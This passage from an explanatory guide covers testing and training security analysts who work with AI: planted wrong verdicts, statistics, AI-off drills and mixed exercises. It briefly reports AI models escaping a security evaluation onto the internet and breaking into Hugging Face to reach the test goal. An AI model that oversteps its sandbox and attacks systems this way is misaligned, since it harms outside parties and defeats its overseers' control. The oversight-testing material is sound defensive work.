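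The fake threats usually appear in 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether it was fake. If it was, the screener must inspect the image again without the fake, because the bag could still hold a real weapon.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million tests that showed fake threats to 728 screeners at a European airport. They compared the scores with covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more of the fakes also did better in the covert tests. A screener who scored one standard deviation above average on the fakes had about 1.5 times the average screener's odds of passing a covert test. But screeners caught a larger share of the fakes than of the real items, so catching 90% of the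 fakes doesn't mean that a screener would catch 90% of real bombs.

Some of the fakes were probably too easy to recognise, and screeners who learn to spot bad fakes may stop looking for weapons. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images. About a third looked unrealistic. Some showed a gun passing through the heel of a shoe, and others put the weapon where no terrorist would hide it. The problem was far more common for loose items in a tray (65%) than for bags (8%).

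It is less clear whether the fakes make people better at the job. Catch rates at the airport Buser and colleagues studied rose over four years, but the screeners may have learned to recognize the fake images. Chen and Howe tested the idea for breast screening by adding enough fake targets to a laboratory search task that 44% of images contained one. In their more realistic experiment, people found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms. They saw no convincing improvement in people's ability to tell targets from non-targets, and advised against a clinical trial.

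Changing analysts' threshold for raising an alarm may be useful in a SOC. If "harmless" verdicts make analysts too reluctant to raise one, an occasional planted error makes them more willing. It can also make them too willing, so here too a team has to count false alarms as well as catches.

### How to plant errors in a SOC

A SOC would mostly plant wrong verdicts rather than threats, which are what airports plant. This raises Bainbridge's objection that operators stop trusting a machine when someone raises its failure rate. Suppose analysts at the company in the example review 88 closed emails a month, with about two real AI errors among them, and a manager adds four planted ones. An analyst who doesn't know which errors were planted would think the AI nearly three times as bad as it is. Telling analysts soon afterwards which ones were planted should prevent most of this.

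1. **Start from a case whose answer is certain.** A confirmed attack from last year is ideal. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing judgement in science, recommends establishing the answer independently, keeping a verified copy, and introducing a single known error. If several things are wrong with the case, nobody can tell which one the analyst noticed.
2. **Make the error believable.** Copy the ways in which AI really fails. In Tsegai and colleagues' tests, the AI often dismissed an attack because its searches had returned nothing, although the evidence was elsewhere. Bono's method of borrowing the explanation from a similar harmless case also works well. At the dental software company, an old phishing email that imitated a supplier could carry the explanation for that supplier's genuine invoice. Ask a colleague to look for giveaways, such as an old date.
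3. **Plant the kind of attack that matters.** Chen and Howe describe an experiment in which people often saw a water bottle as a target and still missed the rare gun. Frequent fake invoices probably won't make anyone better at noticing a stolen administrator account.
4. **Include correct verdicts.** Recycle some harmless cases with the AI's correct verdict attached. Otherwise analysts will learn that any case that looks recycled is a trap.
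5. **Protect live operations.** Never change the verdict on a real alert. Add a copy of an old case, with dead links and disarmed attachments, and make sure that no automatic system acts on it by blocking a customer or disabling an account. One person who isn't taking the test keeps the list of planted cases, steps in before an analyst wakes the chief executive, and cancels the test if a real incident begins. Afterwards that person removes the copies from the records, so that they don't distort the company's statistics.
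6. **Tell people that tests happen, but not when.** Airport screeners know that the system monitors them. Analysts who discover a secret test may reasonably wonder what else is fake, including the next real alarm.
7. **Reveal the answer promptly.** Once the analyst has decided, show them that the case was planted and which piece of evidence gave the attack away. Do this for misses as well as catches.
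8. **Don't punish misses.** Analysts who fear a bad score can protect themselves by escalating everything. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training overseers on cases where the AI is known to be wrong, and making sure that overriding it carries no career cost when the organisation measures people by how much they process.

An experiment with programmers gives some support for giving people prompt feedback. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six tasks with an AI agent that sometimes wrote faulty code. Some faults were silent, meaning the code still passed the automatic checks. Participants caught and fixed 28% of the silent faults in the first three tasks. They then saw their results, and fixed 51% in the next three. The experiment had no comparison group without feedback, so practice may explain part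 of the improvement.

The extra care may not last. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible failure, and one of 11 when a faultless task came in between. These numbers are small, but they fit the finding that the effect of a burst of frequent targets wears off quickly. They suggest that a few planted errors spread over each month would work better than twenty in one afternoon.

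Participants who missed a fault usually didn't realize it. They rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 34 of 43 misses. Most analysts in Swimlane's survey also felt sure of themselves, but a SOC can't rely on that confidence. Time spent was a better indicator, as participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Rewarding analysts for speed may therefore lead them to miss more faults.

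A planted verdict tests only the person who reads it, so if the AI closes alerts that no person opens, the team has to plant an attack instead and see whether anyone finds out about it. Allodi (2020) describes SAIBERSOC, a tool that feeds artificial attacks into a working SOC and measures what the staff detect and how long they take. In a trial on real SOC equipment, 124 students played the analysts. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that companies developing AI similarly measure the share of planted flaws that neither the AI monitors nor the human reviewers catch. It adds that nobody has yet published such a test of the human reviewers.

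### How many planted errors a team needs

Most teams will want to draw conclusions long before they have enough data. The table gives the 95% interval for analysts' true catch rate when they catch half of the planted errors. It uses Wilson's method, which suits small samples.

| Planted errors | Caught | Plausible true catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 24% to 76% |
| 20 | 10 | 30% to 70% |
| 50 | 25 | 37% to 63% |
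| 100 | 50 | 40% to 60% |

After planting 20 errors, the team still can't tell whether its analysts catch most of the AI's mistakes. It can rule out only very high and very low catch rates, which may be enough to decide whether to worry.

Comparing two conditions takes more. A team might want to know whether analysts miss more attacks when they see the AI's verdict than when they judge first. If the true miss rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of items needed in each condition is roughly

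*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The factor 7.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% risk of seeing one that isn't there. For Bono's 17% and 46%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.141 + 0.248) / 0.084, or about 36. A more exact version gives 39, so about 40 items per condition is a sensible minimum for a very large effect like this one. To show that training had raised the catch rate from 50% to 70%, a team would need more than 90 items before the training and as many after it.

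The answers also have to be independent, and in a small team they aren't. Forty answers from 40 analysts are better evidence about analysts in general than 20 answers from each of two, because one person tends to repeat the same mistake. If each analyst gives *m* answers and the correlation between them is *r*, the equivalent number of independent answers is the total divided by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With two analysts, 20 answers each and a modest correlation of 0.1, the 40 answers are equivalent to about 14 independent ones.

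Differences in difficulty between cases can also distort the results. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, the share of people who caught the silent fault ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. A team that happens to use easy cases in spring and hard ones in autumn will seem to have lost skill even if it hasn't. To avoid this, it should prepare all the cases together and divide them at random between the two tests.

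Small numbers of planted errors are least adequate for judging individuals. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per airport screener gave a rough ranking, as long as the images weren't too easy. They advise a higher standard of reliability, which took 214 images on average, before a score has personal consequences such as compulsory retraining. A screener at the airport they studied saw about 345 planted images in six months. An analyst who gets five planted errors a month would need about three and a half years to reach 214, and both the analyst and the AI would have changed by then.

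The dental software company, with two analysts, will therefore never have good statistics on either of them. It can still use each planted error as a lesson, and pool a year's results to see whether the analysts together catch nearly all the errors or hardly any. It could also give them 20 old cases in one sitting, half with false verdicts. This would show whether they can catch the AI's mistakes, but not whether they do so on a busy workday, because people look harder when they expect errors.

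## Practising with the AI switched off

A team that uses planted errors to test how well people check a running AI can also switch it off to test what they can do without it. Some security teams faced a real loss of AI on Friday 12 June 2026, after the US government barred foreign nationals, even those living in the United States, from using Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

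The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) was sending Fable 5 a message about once a minute that evening and lost access at 9:59 p.m. Users saw an error message with an instruction to switch to an older model, Opus 4.8. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July.

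### What security teams said they lost

Camille Stewart Gloster, a former US deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government that many companies with access to Mythos had been using it to find vulnerabilities and test their defensive workflows (*Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*, 2026). Security leaders wrote an open letter asking the government to lift the suspension order, which they said had "taken the best models away from defenders". SC Media counted 126 signatures, at least 26 of them from current or former heads of security.

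The letter itself suggests the loss was modest. It argued that the models were not especially dangerous because they were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and it named other models that could do similar code review. If that is right, a team could have switched to one of those. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, said that the letter contradicted itself and that most defenders would have had no access to Mythos anyway. The letter's statements are compatible, since a model can be the best without being far ahead, but the signatories can't also claim that its absence was crippling.

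Teams had also had very little time to become dependent on either model, because Anthropic released both on 9 June, three days before the order. All its other models, including Opus 4.8, kept running. *Mythos*, an article by the practitioners O'Connor and Roccia for the SANS Institute, describes how Fable 5 passed even small security questions to Opus 4.8. Many SOCs may therefore have been getting their security answers from that model on both Friday and Saturday.

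The complaints came within days, from people who wanted the government to reverse its decision, so they are weak evidence of harm. O'Connor (2026), in the later *SANS Threat Analysis Rundown in Review*, describes defenders' frustration and argues that the restrictions probably hurt them more than attackers. O'Connor gives no figures for stopped scans or late patches, and nobody else seems to have published any. The episode is good evidence that a team can lose a model in one evening, but not of how a team that relied on the model would cope.

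### Four levels of loss

O'Connor and Roccia advise teams to treat a model as a "revocable dependency", which means keeping a list of the models they use and a replacement for each. That is sensible, but a replacement covers only some of the losses a team might face.

| What is gone | How it could happen | What people still have | What a drill tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best model | A government order, or the supplier retires it | Weaker models from the same supplier | Whether the tools switch over, and how many more mistakes they make |
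| One supplier | A long outage, or a ban on the supplier | Other suppliers' models | Contracts, permissions and hidden dependence on that supplier |
| All generative AI | An intruder may be manipulating the AI tools, so the team turns them off | Log searches, detection rules and other ordinary software | Whether people can investigate and decide |
| All automation | A failed upgrade takes down the central log system and email | Logs on each machine, phones and paper | Whether people can find evidence and reach each other |

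**Losing the best model** is mostly a problem for engineers. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises affected companies to check model names, aliases, routing rules and fallback behaviour in every tool that might call a suspended model, and to check whether customer commitments and data rules allow the substitute. An outage is easy to notice, but if a tool switches to a weaker model without warning, analysts will keep trusting it. The weaker model may close more alerts about real attacks, as the smaller of two models did in Canale's tests. The drill should therefore include running a set of old cases through the replacement.

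Organisations have also **lost a supplier**. In February 2026 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over contract terms. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that in March the Pentagon told the military to stop too, and barred defence contractors from using the models in government work. A company that prepares for this by buying two AI products may find that both run on the same supplier's model. To check, engineers can block that supplier's addresses on a test network for an hour and see what stops working.

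A company can **lose all its generative AI** even if it has several suppliers. If an intruder steals an administrator account that the AI tools run under, the intruder could read what the tools find or change their instructions, so the team would have to switch them off. One government order could also cover more than one supplier, since most of the leading models come from a single country, as O'Connor and Roccia point out.

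A model on the company's own machines would keep working after such an order, but it has other weaknesses. O'Connor notes that some Chinese models of this kind have filters for topics sensitive to the Chinese government. An attacker could plant text that sets off those filters and interrupts the analysis.

**Losing all automation** can leave people without the systems they normally use to respond. Between 12 and 17 November 2026, Microsoft's email failed for more than 450 million users, and the US National Security Agency's classified internal network went offline, according to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *'Vulnageddon' Arrives, and It's Here to Stay a While*. None of the organisations affected that week blamed an attacker, and in most cases the cause was an upgrade or a fix that went wrong. *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* (Goldstein,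 2026) calls this "the scary part". The outages were not failures of AI tools, but a SOC that keeps its emergency phone numbers in email would have had trouble finding them.

A spare supplier greatly reduces the time a team spends without AI. Suppose each of two suppliers is unavailable 2% of the time, or about 175 hours a year. If their failures were independent, both would be down together only 0.04% of the time, or about three and a half hours a year. In Singh and colleagues' model, the value of unaided skill is proportional to how often people need it, so the skill would be worth a fiftieth as much. Real failures are not independent, because both services may depend on the same internet connection or the same government. A spare supplier is still worth buying, and a company that has one can reasonably spend less time preparing for outages.

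Practising a switch from one AI to another won't improve anyone's skill, because analysts still start with a finished summary and get no more practice at working out what to look for. So engineers can handle the loss of a model or supplier as a technical test, and analysts should spend most of their practice time working without any generative AI.

### Running the drill

1. **Write down one objective.** It should name a skill the company has decided to keep and a standard, such as "an analyst can list every account an intruder used within three hours, without AI". "See how we cope without AI" is too vague, because almost any result would satisfy it.
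2. **Set safety limits.** Name one person who can stop the drill, and agree that a real incident stops it at once. Leave automatic blocking and other live defences on. To practise losing all automation, use a copy of the systems, because switching off real detection would help a real intruder.
3. **Choose recorded cases or live work.** Recorded cases are safer and have known answers, but they leave out the interruptions of a normal shift. For live work, the company needs a *shadow team*, a second group that handles the same alerts with AI as usual. Only the shadow team's decisions take effect. When the two groups disagree, someone investigates, and may find an AI error that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. The price is having two groups do the same work.
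4. **Put the procedures on paper.** Print the instructions for searching logs, disabling accounts and restoring systems, along with a network diagram and phone numbers. People should use only the printed copy during the drill, since that is how they will discover that page four describes a server the company got rid of last year.
5. **Switch off every AI tool in scope.** List them first. Log search products, email programs and web browsers often include an AI assistant, and search engines put AI answers above the results. Decide whether people may search the web, and tell them.
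6. **Set time limits.** Take them from the real task. When the time is up, record how far people got, even if they were about to finish.
7. **Hand the work back to the AI.** Write down which alerts people closed, which accounts they disabled and which questions are still open. Otherwise the AI may start the same investigation again, or treat a disabled account as a new problem. Run a few old cases before relying on it, because it may have changed while it was away. Fable 5 came back with a new safety filter that more often flagged harmless coding and debugging requests.
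8. **Review the drill the same day.** Compare the findings with the correct answer, and give every repair an owner and a date. People should write the lessons themselves before they ask an AI to tidy them up. O'Connor and Roccia pass on advice from Heather Barnhart, a colleague at SANS, to keep "lessons learned" as human work.

Live drills are difficult for the dental software company because it has only two analysts and a contractor. If both analysts are in the drill, the contractor is the whole shadow team. The company should start with recorded cases and have the contractor look after the real alerts.

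### A four-hour drill on a stolen administrator account

An administrator account can create other accounts and change how systems work, so an intruder who steals one can do a great deal of damage. The dental software company wants to know whether its analysts could trace such a theft without generative AI. It asks its outside testing firm to stage one on a copy of the company's systems, collect the logs and send somebody to run the drill. A complete beginner would get lost and learn little from a four-hour drill, so the analyst hired last year has already worked through several supervised cases.

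The organiser has a list of seven facts that a thorough investigation should find:

- On Tuesday afternoon, a support worker followed a link in a chat message and typed a password into a fake login page.
- The intruder logged in as the support worker.
- A shared support document contained the administrator's password.
- At 2:10 on Wednesday morning, the intruder logged in as the administrator.
- The intruder created another account, "report-sync".
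- The intruder turned off logging on one server for 45 minutes.
- The intruder copied a clinic's patient list.

During the drill, the organiser introduces new events or information, which exercise planners call *injects*.

| Time | What happens | What the organiser watches for |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The organiser explains the rules, suspends the AI accounts and hands out the printed procedures, a network diagram and a list of who can use what | Whether anyone doesn't know what is allowed |
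| 9:20 | An alert: the administrator account logged in at 2:10 a.m. from an unfamiliar address. The analysts work separately and ask for the logs they want | Which logs they ask for first, and why |
| 10:00 | Inject: the engineer who owns the account says, "I was asleep" | Whether they now look for how the password got out |
| 10:15 | Deadline: each analyst decides whether to disable the account, which also sends the clinics' appointment reminders at 11:00 | Whether they weigh the harm on each side |
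| 10:45 | The analysts compare notes and go on together, with the newer one leading | Who does the thinking |
| 11:15 | Inject: a clinic has received a threatening email that quotes its patients' appointments | Whether they connect it to the login |
| 12:00 | Deadline: a list of every account and machine the intruder used | Whether "report-sync" is on it |
| 12:15 | Written handover. The organiser switches the AI back on and gives it the same logs | Whether the notes make sense to someone who wasn't there |
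| 12:30 | Review, until 1:00 | What to repair, and who will do it |

The analysts have to make the 10:15 decision before they know everything, as they would in a real theft. Disabling the account is easy to undo, but dental patients may miss appointments if nobody sends the reminders. A good answer might be to disable it at once and have an engineer send the reminders from another account. The organiser should give credit for the reasoning, since an analyst who disables every account would also get this one right.

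The drill includes the server with no logs because analysts can easily mistake an empty search result for a sign that nothing is wrong, as the AI did in Tsegai and colleagues' tests. An analyst who knows that this server normally writes hundreds of lines an hour will ask why it wrote nothing between 2:20 and 3:05.

Suppose the senior analyst finds six of the seven facts and the newer one finds four. Both disable the administrator account in time, but neither finds "report-sync", so in a real attack the intruder would still have access. The AI finds it within a minute of being switched back on. The drill is still useful because it tests what the company can do without AI. In the review, the company finds that the printed procedure covers disabling a stolen account but not checking which accounts it created. The company can add a line about this, then run a drill with a different case to see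 whether it helps.

If the senior analyst had found all seven facts and the AI only six, the company would instead have learned that the AI can miss a fact the analyst catches. The company should record both kinds of result.

### The Mock SOC

*Tools Make Me Snore*, a February 2025 workshop paper by Hahn, Cherry and colleagues, describes a design for this sort of practice, a "Mock SOC" at the University of South Florida. The team built it after talking to working analysts. Sixteen students, all aiming for careers in cybersecurity, took part in groups of five, six and five.

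The researchers set up a small network of two login servers and three workstations, and carried out a real attack on it. The attack began with a phishing link in a chat message, moved on to a stolen employee account and then an administrator account, and ended with data theft. The researchers ran the logs through scripts that extracted the details an investigator would need, such as the time, user and type of event, so that students could read them without knowing any specialised software. They kept plenty of harmless events in the logs, and also prepared logs from machines that the attack had not touched.

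Each session was planned to last three to four hours, but the published timetable gave only 45 minutes to the main investigation. Students also had a 20-minute introduction to the technology and half an hour with the opening documents. The rest was for breaks, a walk through one possible solution, and a group discussion.

Students began with a description of the problem, a network diagram and a list of employees and their access. They had to ask for everything else and explain why they wanted it. An AI tool usually collects the relevant evidence for the analyst, so this design gives practice in a step that the AI normally takes over. This step seems hard, since the students had trouble knowing where to start. The requests also give the organiser a record of each person's reasoning, which a final answer doesn't provide. The dental company's drill borrows the opening documents and the rule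 that people must ask for logs.

Seven of the 16 students understood the whole attack (three of five in the first session, three of six in the second and one of five in the third). In the second session, those who didn't finish had found only the phishing link. In the third, everyone began with the computer logs and needed a hint to look at the chat messages. Organisers should write down any hints they give, so that someone who needed three isn't judged as capable as someone who needed none.

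Students in the Mock SOC could search the web, and some used AI summaries to look up topics, so it was not an AI-off drill. But students in the first session left permitted resources unused, as if they were taking a closed-book exam. A SOC that copies the design for an AI-off drill has to ban AI and make clear what is still allowed.

### Knowledge that dates and reasoning that lasts

Hahn and colleagues removed the tools because they distinguish "perishable" skills from "non-perishable" ones. Knowing a particular log search product is perishable, because products change and the next employer may use a different one. Critical thinking, such as asking why someone changed a password just after opening a message, remains useful with any product. This distinction supports the earlier decision to let analysts forget command syntax, and is a good reason not to build a year of practice around one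 vendor's product.

Calling reasoning a "non-perishable" skill could mislead a manager. Reasoning doesn't go out of date, but people can still get worse at it, and pilots who stopped flying lost it faster than their hand skills. The skills that stay relevant longest may therefore need the most practice.

Removing the tools also means analysts don't practise searching for logs. In a real AI outage, they would have to get the logs from the company's own search system, and an analyst who reasons well but can't run a search would be stuck. A sensible compromise is to use prepared logs while people are learning to investigate, and the company's real search system in later drills. The dental company could run its stolen-account case with the real search system for the senior analyst and with prepared logs for the newer one.

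The study can't show that the training works, because nobody tested the students beforehand and there was no untrained comparison group. The seven who understood the attack may have been able to do so before they arrived, and at least one student had already worked in a SOC. The drop from three in five to one in five between the first and last sessions could easily be due to chance.

Students said the exercise challenged them, and Hahn and colleagues take this as a sign that it is effective, but people can enjoy a challenge without learning much from it. A better test would be to give the Mock SOC to a randomly chosen half of a larger group and then compare how the two halves handle a new attack.

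The study shows that such an exercise is feasible, and that a scenario without specialised tools can still be hard. Designing a scenario took two to three months at first, and the researchers report that their method cut this to weeks. Even that is far too long for the dental company's two analysts, so it makes sense to pay the testing firm for one good scenario and reuse it in later drills with the names, times and entry point changed.

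### How drills go wrong

A drill can fail because people have too much warning. If analysts know the date two weeks ahead, they can clear their queue, reread the procedures and have an AI write them a crib sheet. They will do well, but the company won't know how they would have managed on an ordinary Friday evening. The preparation is useful in itself, so everyone should know the date of the first drill. After that, the manager can announce a drill within the next two months and tell the exact day only to the organiser and whoever is covering the real alerts.

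People who suddenly lose their AI in a surprise drill may do badly at first, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments, so the organiser should record results by the hour. If an analyst is slow until ten o'clock and then works well, the company may need a better first page in its printed procedures more than a training course.

People may also use AI secretly during a drill. Elastic's *2026 SANS SOC Survey* (2026), a software company's commentary on Crowley's survey, warns about analysts who turn to AI on their own. They may not count a chatbot on their phone among the tools the drill is meant to remove. Commenting on the June order, Gloster similarly warned that blunt restrictions can "push workarounds into less transparent channels".

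Suspending the company's AI accounts won't stop someone from using a personal one. O'Connor suggests checking the company's existing logs to see which AI services its staff use, and engineers could block those services on the drill network. Having the organiser in the room also helps, as does asking for the log entry behind every finding. If someone does use AI, the organiser should find out at which step. If three people turned to AI at the same step, the instructions probably have a gap there. People are more likely to admit using AI if nobody gets into trouble for it.

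In a mixed group, the senior analyst may decide every step while the others type. The team finishes early, but the newer analysts have practised following directions, which they already get from the AI every day. This is hard to spot from group results. In the Mock SOC, students who worked together did no better or worse than those who worked alone, but they often gave similar answers in the discussion afterwards, so an organiser couldn't easily tell who had worked out the answers.

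Having people start alone and write down their own conclusions, as in the dental company's drill, solves part of the problem. When they start working together, the newer analyst should choose the next step, while the senior may answer questions but not volunteer suggestions. This is slower, and the senior may find it maddening. In some drills, the organiser can send the senior out of the room at the start with the inject "on holiday, no phone signal". This tests whether the company's plan for losing the AI depends on one person being at work that day.

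## Running exercises that mix people and AI

A mixed exercise lets a team practise noticing that the AI has gone wrong, deciding to stop using it, and taking over a half-finished investigation. People in an AI-off drill know from the start that they have to do the work themselves, but a real incident is more likely to begin with the AI working normally.

### Three formats

The usual starting point is Special Publication 800-84 from NIST, the US standards institute. *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) describes two kinds of exercise. In a *tabletop exercise*, people talk through an emergency while a facilitator asks them questions. In a *functional exercise*, they do their actual jobs in a simulated environment, which for a security team usually means a copy of the network. Security teams also use live red-team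 tests, in which the red team attacks the organisation's real systems and the SOC usually doesn't know when the attack will happen.

| Format | What it trains well | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | Who decides, who phones whom, when to stop trusting the AI | Whether people can do the work they describe |
| Functional exercise | Investigating, checking the AI's output, taking over halfway | Noticing an attack on a dull day, since everyone expects one |
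| Live red-team test | Noticing an attack that nobody announced | Repeated practice, since each test is costly and could disrupt real systems |

A tabletop exercise takes two to eight hours and may reveal, for example, that nobody knows who is allowed to switch off the AI. But an analyst who says "I'd check the original logs" gets the same credit whether or not they could find them. A team needs a functional exercise to practise a skill it has decided to keep.

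Grance and colleagues treat an exercise mainly as a way to check that an emergency plan works. A plan can work even if the senior analyst does all the thinking, so a team that wants to train people has to add objectives for individuals. Their guide also predates AI assistants. Nelson (2026) notes in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* that NIST's 2025 guidance on handling incidents still doesn't presume that defenders use AI.

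### The order of work

Grance and colleagues recommend starting at least a month ahead for a simple tabletop exercise and three months ahead for a complex one. Most of their steps also suit a functional exercise with AI in it:

1. **Set the objectives.** The dental software company might choose "each analyst can tell when the AI's account conflicts with another record, and can finish the investigation without it".
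2. **Assign the roles.** A facilitator runs the exercise and a data collector writes down what people do. Both need to know the plan and the objectives well. A mixed exercise also needs someone to control the AI.
3. **Write the scenario.** This is the story of the incident, in order. Every event should force a decision that the objectives mention, and the rest can go.
4. **Write the injects.** For each one, note the time, who delivers it, what it should prompt people to do, and what happens if they do nothing.
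5. **Observe.** Decide beforehand what the data collector will record. With AI involved, this should include who proposed each step first, a person or the AI, because the team's final answer won't show it.
6. **Review.** Discuss the exercise immediately afterwards, then write a report that compares the results with the objectives.

Grance and colleagues advise training people in their duties before an exercise. They also suggest that managers and technical staff hold separate tabletop exercises before a joint one. A company with two analysts can probably start with a joint exercise.

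### Deciding what the AI does

The AI can play the attacker, help the defenders, or do both. An AI attacker's main advantage over a script is that it can respond to what the defenders do. *Red Kraken*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a tabletop exercise in July 2026 in which an AI agent played China against members of two US House committees. Each side had a limited number of tokens to spread over ten targets, such as ports and logistics software. The agent began with West Coast ports. When the players protected the main transport hubs, it added attacks on the commercial software they had left exposed, and then targeted the data they based their decisions on.

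The agent may have made the game more realistic, as CSIS concludes, but this was one game with CSIS's own agent, and nobody ran it with a human attacker for comparison. Spreading tokens also gives no practice in investigating an attack.

An AI attacker may also break into systems outside the exercise. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July that some of its models had found a way onto the internet during a security evaluation and broken into Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models, to achieve the goal of the test. A practice network with an AI attacker should therefore have no connection to the internet or the company's real systems, and an engineer should check this before the exercise starts.

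An exercise with AI on both sides is closer to what a SOC now faces, but each run will differ, and it is hard to tell whether the defenders did badly or the attacker did well. A team new to these exercises should use a scripted attack and give AI only to the defenders.

The organiser also has to decide who may overrule the AI. For a small SOC, a sensible rule is that the AI may read and recommend, but a named analyst must approve anything that changes a system. Any analyst, including the newest, may reject a recommendation. Analysts should write down their reason whether they accept or reject it, because accepting would be less work if only rejections needed a reason. Where the AI blocks accounts by itself, the exercise should include a wrong block to test how quickly someone can undo it.

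"Take over when the AI seems unreliable" is too vague for a busy morning. The company could instead hand control to a person whenever one of these things happens:

- The AI's account conflicts with a record from another machine.
- The AI can't point to the log entry behind a claim.
- The next action would be hard to undo or would disrupt the clinics.
- An intruder may control the AI's account or the data it reads.

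Whoever takes over should first stop the AI's automatic actions, then separate claims that someone has confirmed in the logs from those that come only from the AI.

### How people used AI in a 24-hour hacking contest

People may not follow such rules when they are in a hurry. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) recorded how contestants used an AI assistant during a *capture-the-flag* contest, where teams solve security puzzles and each solution reveals a piece of secret text that proves they succeeded. The researchers, from IBM and the university William & Mary, wrote 17 new puzzles with help from a security firm. Of the 95 contestants, 41 joined the study, most of them undergraduates. The assistant could use several of Anthropic's models, and 38 people produced 2,299 messages with it.

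Before the contest, 80% of participants expected to work with the AI by trial and error, 61% to refine answers together with it, 63% to ask it for confirmation and 41% to reject some of its suggestions. In practice, they most often pasted in the whole puzzle with an instruction such as "solve this". Handing over a whole task had a prevalence of 38%, compared with an average of 16% for refining, confirming and rejecting.

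Most people had also said they preferred to understand a command before running it, but during the contest they rejected fewer than 1% of the commands the AI suggested. The median time between a suggestion and the person's reply with the result was 23 seconds, including the time to run the command. The puzzles' author, who reviewed some of the conversations, thought people were acting as an interface between the AI and the computer.

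Tang and colleagues say in their summary that teams handed the AI larger tasks as the contest went on, but their appendix limits this to lower-scoring teams and people with less experience of AI. Higher-scoring teams gave the AI whole puzzles early on and later broke the work into smaller pieces. The researchers suspect these teams were collecting the easy points first. People under pressure therefore often drift from cooperating with the AI to handing it whole tasks, but skilled people can avoid this.

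Some of the weakest contestants repeatedly pasted the same puzzle into the AI, hoping for a better answer. This worked less often than beginners' other attempts. One beginner instead kept asking the AI to explain things, solved several puzzles, and came second among the contestants with no experience. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) also found that an AI hacking agent gave a beginner structure and guidance, but the only beginner studied was one of the paper's two authors.

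The researchers also ran four AI agents on the same puzzles without human help, each with three models. The best combination scored 4,900 of the 7,700 points, which would have placed it second. It took about four hours and cost $96.32 in model fees (the paper also gives $95.32). This was the best of twelve combinations, and agents got up to three attempts at each puzzle. But it used a model from September 2025, and today's models would probably do better.

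This result makes it hard to use such a contest as training. The way to get the most points for the least effort was to give every task to a good agent, which would have left the person with almost no practice. A SOC gives its analysts the same incentive if it scores a mixed exercise only by whether the team stops the attack.

The best agent's developers went back to the five puzzles it had failed, gave it occasional help, and solved two more, which raised its score to 5,700 and put it in first place. On one puzzle, the agent kept trying to run a program that needed a screen, which it didn't have. A person with experience of such puzzles told it to read the program's code instead. The developers had extra time and knew which puzzles the agent had failed, so the improvement may overstate what people would add during a contest. The person had to know the work already to give that advice, and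 giving it wouldn't teach a beginner the work.

The study didn't test the contestants without AI afterwards or compare them with a group that competed without it, so it can't show that the contest made anyone more dependent on AI. The contestants did practise relying on AI for up to 24 hours, though, and the experiments on programmers suggest that they learned less than they would have by doing the work themselves.

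### Fixing the roles and the time alone

An organiser can design a mixed exercise so that people can't hand everything over:

- **Think first.** Before the AI gives its view of a new event, each person writes down what may have happened and which log would show it.
- **Split the work.** One analyst works with the AI while the other checks its claims in the original logs. They swap halfway through. Without the swap, the person who is better with AI will probably do all the prompting, and the other will get no practice at it.
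- **Include time alone.** For part of the exercise, each analyst works without AI or colleagues, and the organiser scores that part separately.
- **Score the reasons.** As in the baseline test, analysts give the log entry behind each finding.

Tang and colleagues suggest something similar for student contests. The AI would ask for the learner's own hypothesis before giving a hint, begin with concepts instead of commands, and help less as the learner improved. This design is reasonable for the analyst hired last year, but the company wouldn't learn from it how that analyst copes with its ordinary tool, which gives complete answers on request.

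These rules make the exercise slower and less like a normal shift. If the company wants to know how well people and AI perform together, it should leave them out and let people work as they normally do. But it shouldn't count that exercise as practice in unaided work.

### AI-assisted teams against human-only teams

In November 2025 the training company Hack The Box ran a much larger contest, with 36 challenges over 72 hours. Its report, *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, gives some idea of who gains from AI by comparing 120 teams that used AI agents under human oversight with 958 human-only teams. The company sells training for both people and AI agents, and the report recommends buying more of it.

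The report's figures of 73% for AI-assisted teams and 46% for human-only teams are the shares of teams that solved at least one challenge, not the shares of challenges solved. (The report prints the first figure as 73.3%, but the 87 of 120 teams it counts is 72.5%.) AI-assisted teams solved 27% of the challenges, 1.7 times the 16% that human-only teams solved.

Hack The Box also reports the advantage as 3.2 times. The 27% and 16% seem to cover only teams that solved something. Counting the other teams as zero would give about 20% and 7%, a ratio of roughly 2.7. The company's figure is higher because it averages the ratios for each challenge, so a challenge that hardly anyone solved counts as much as one that many teams solved.

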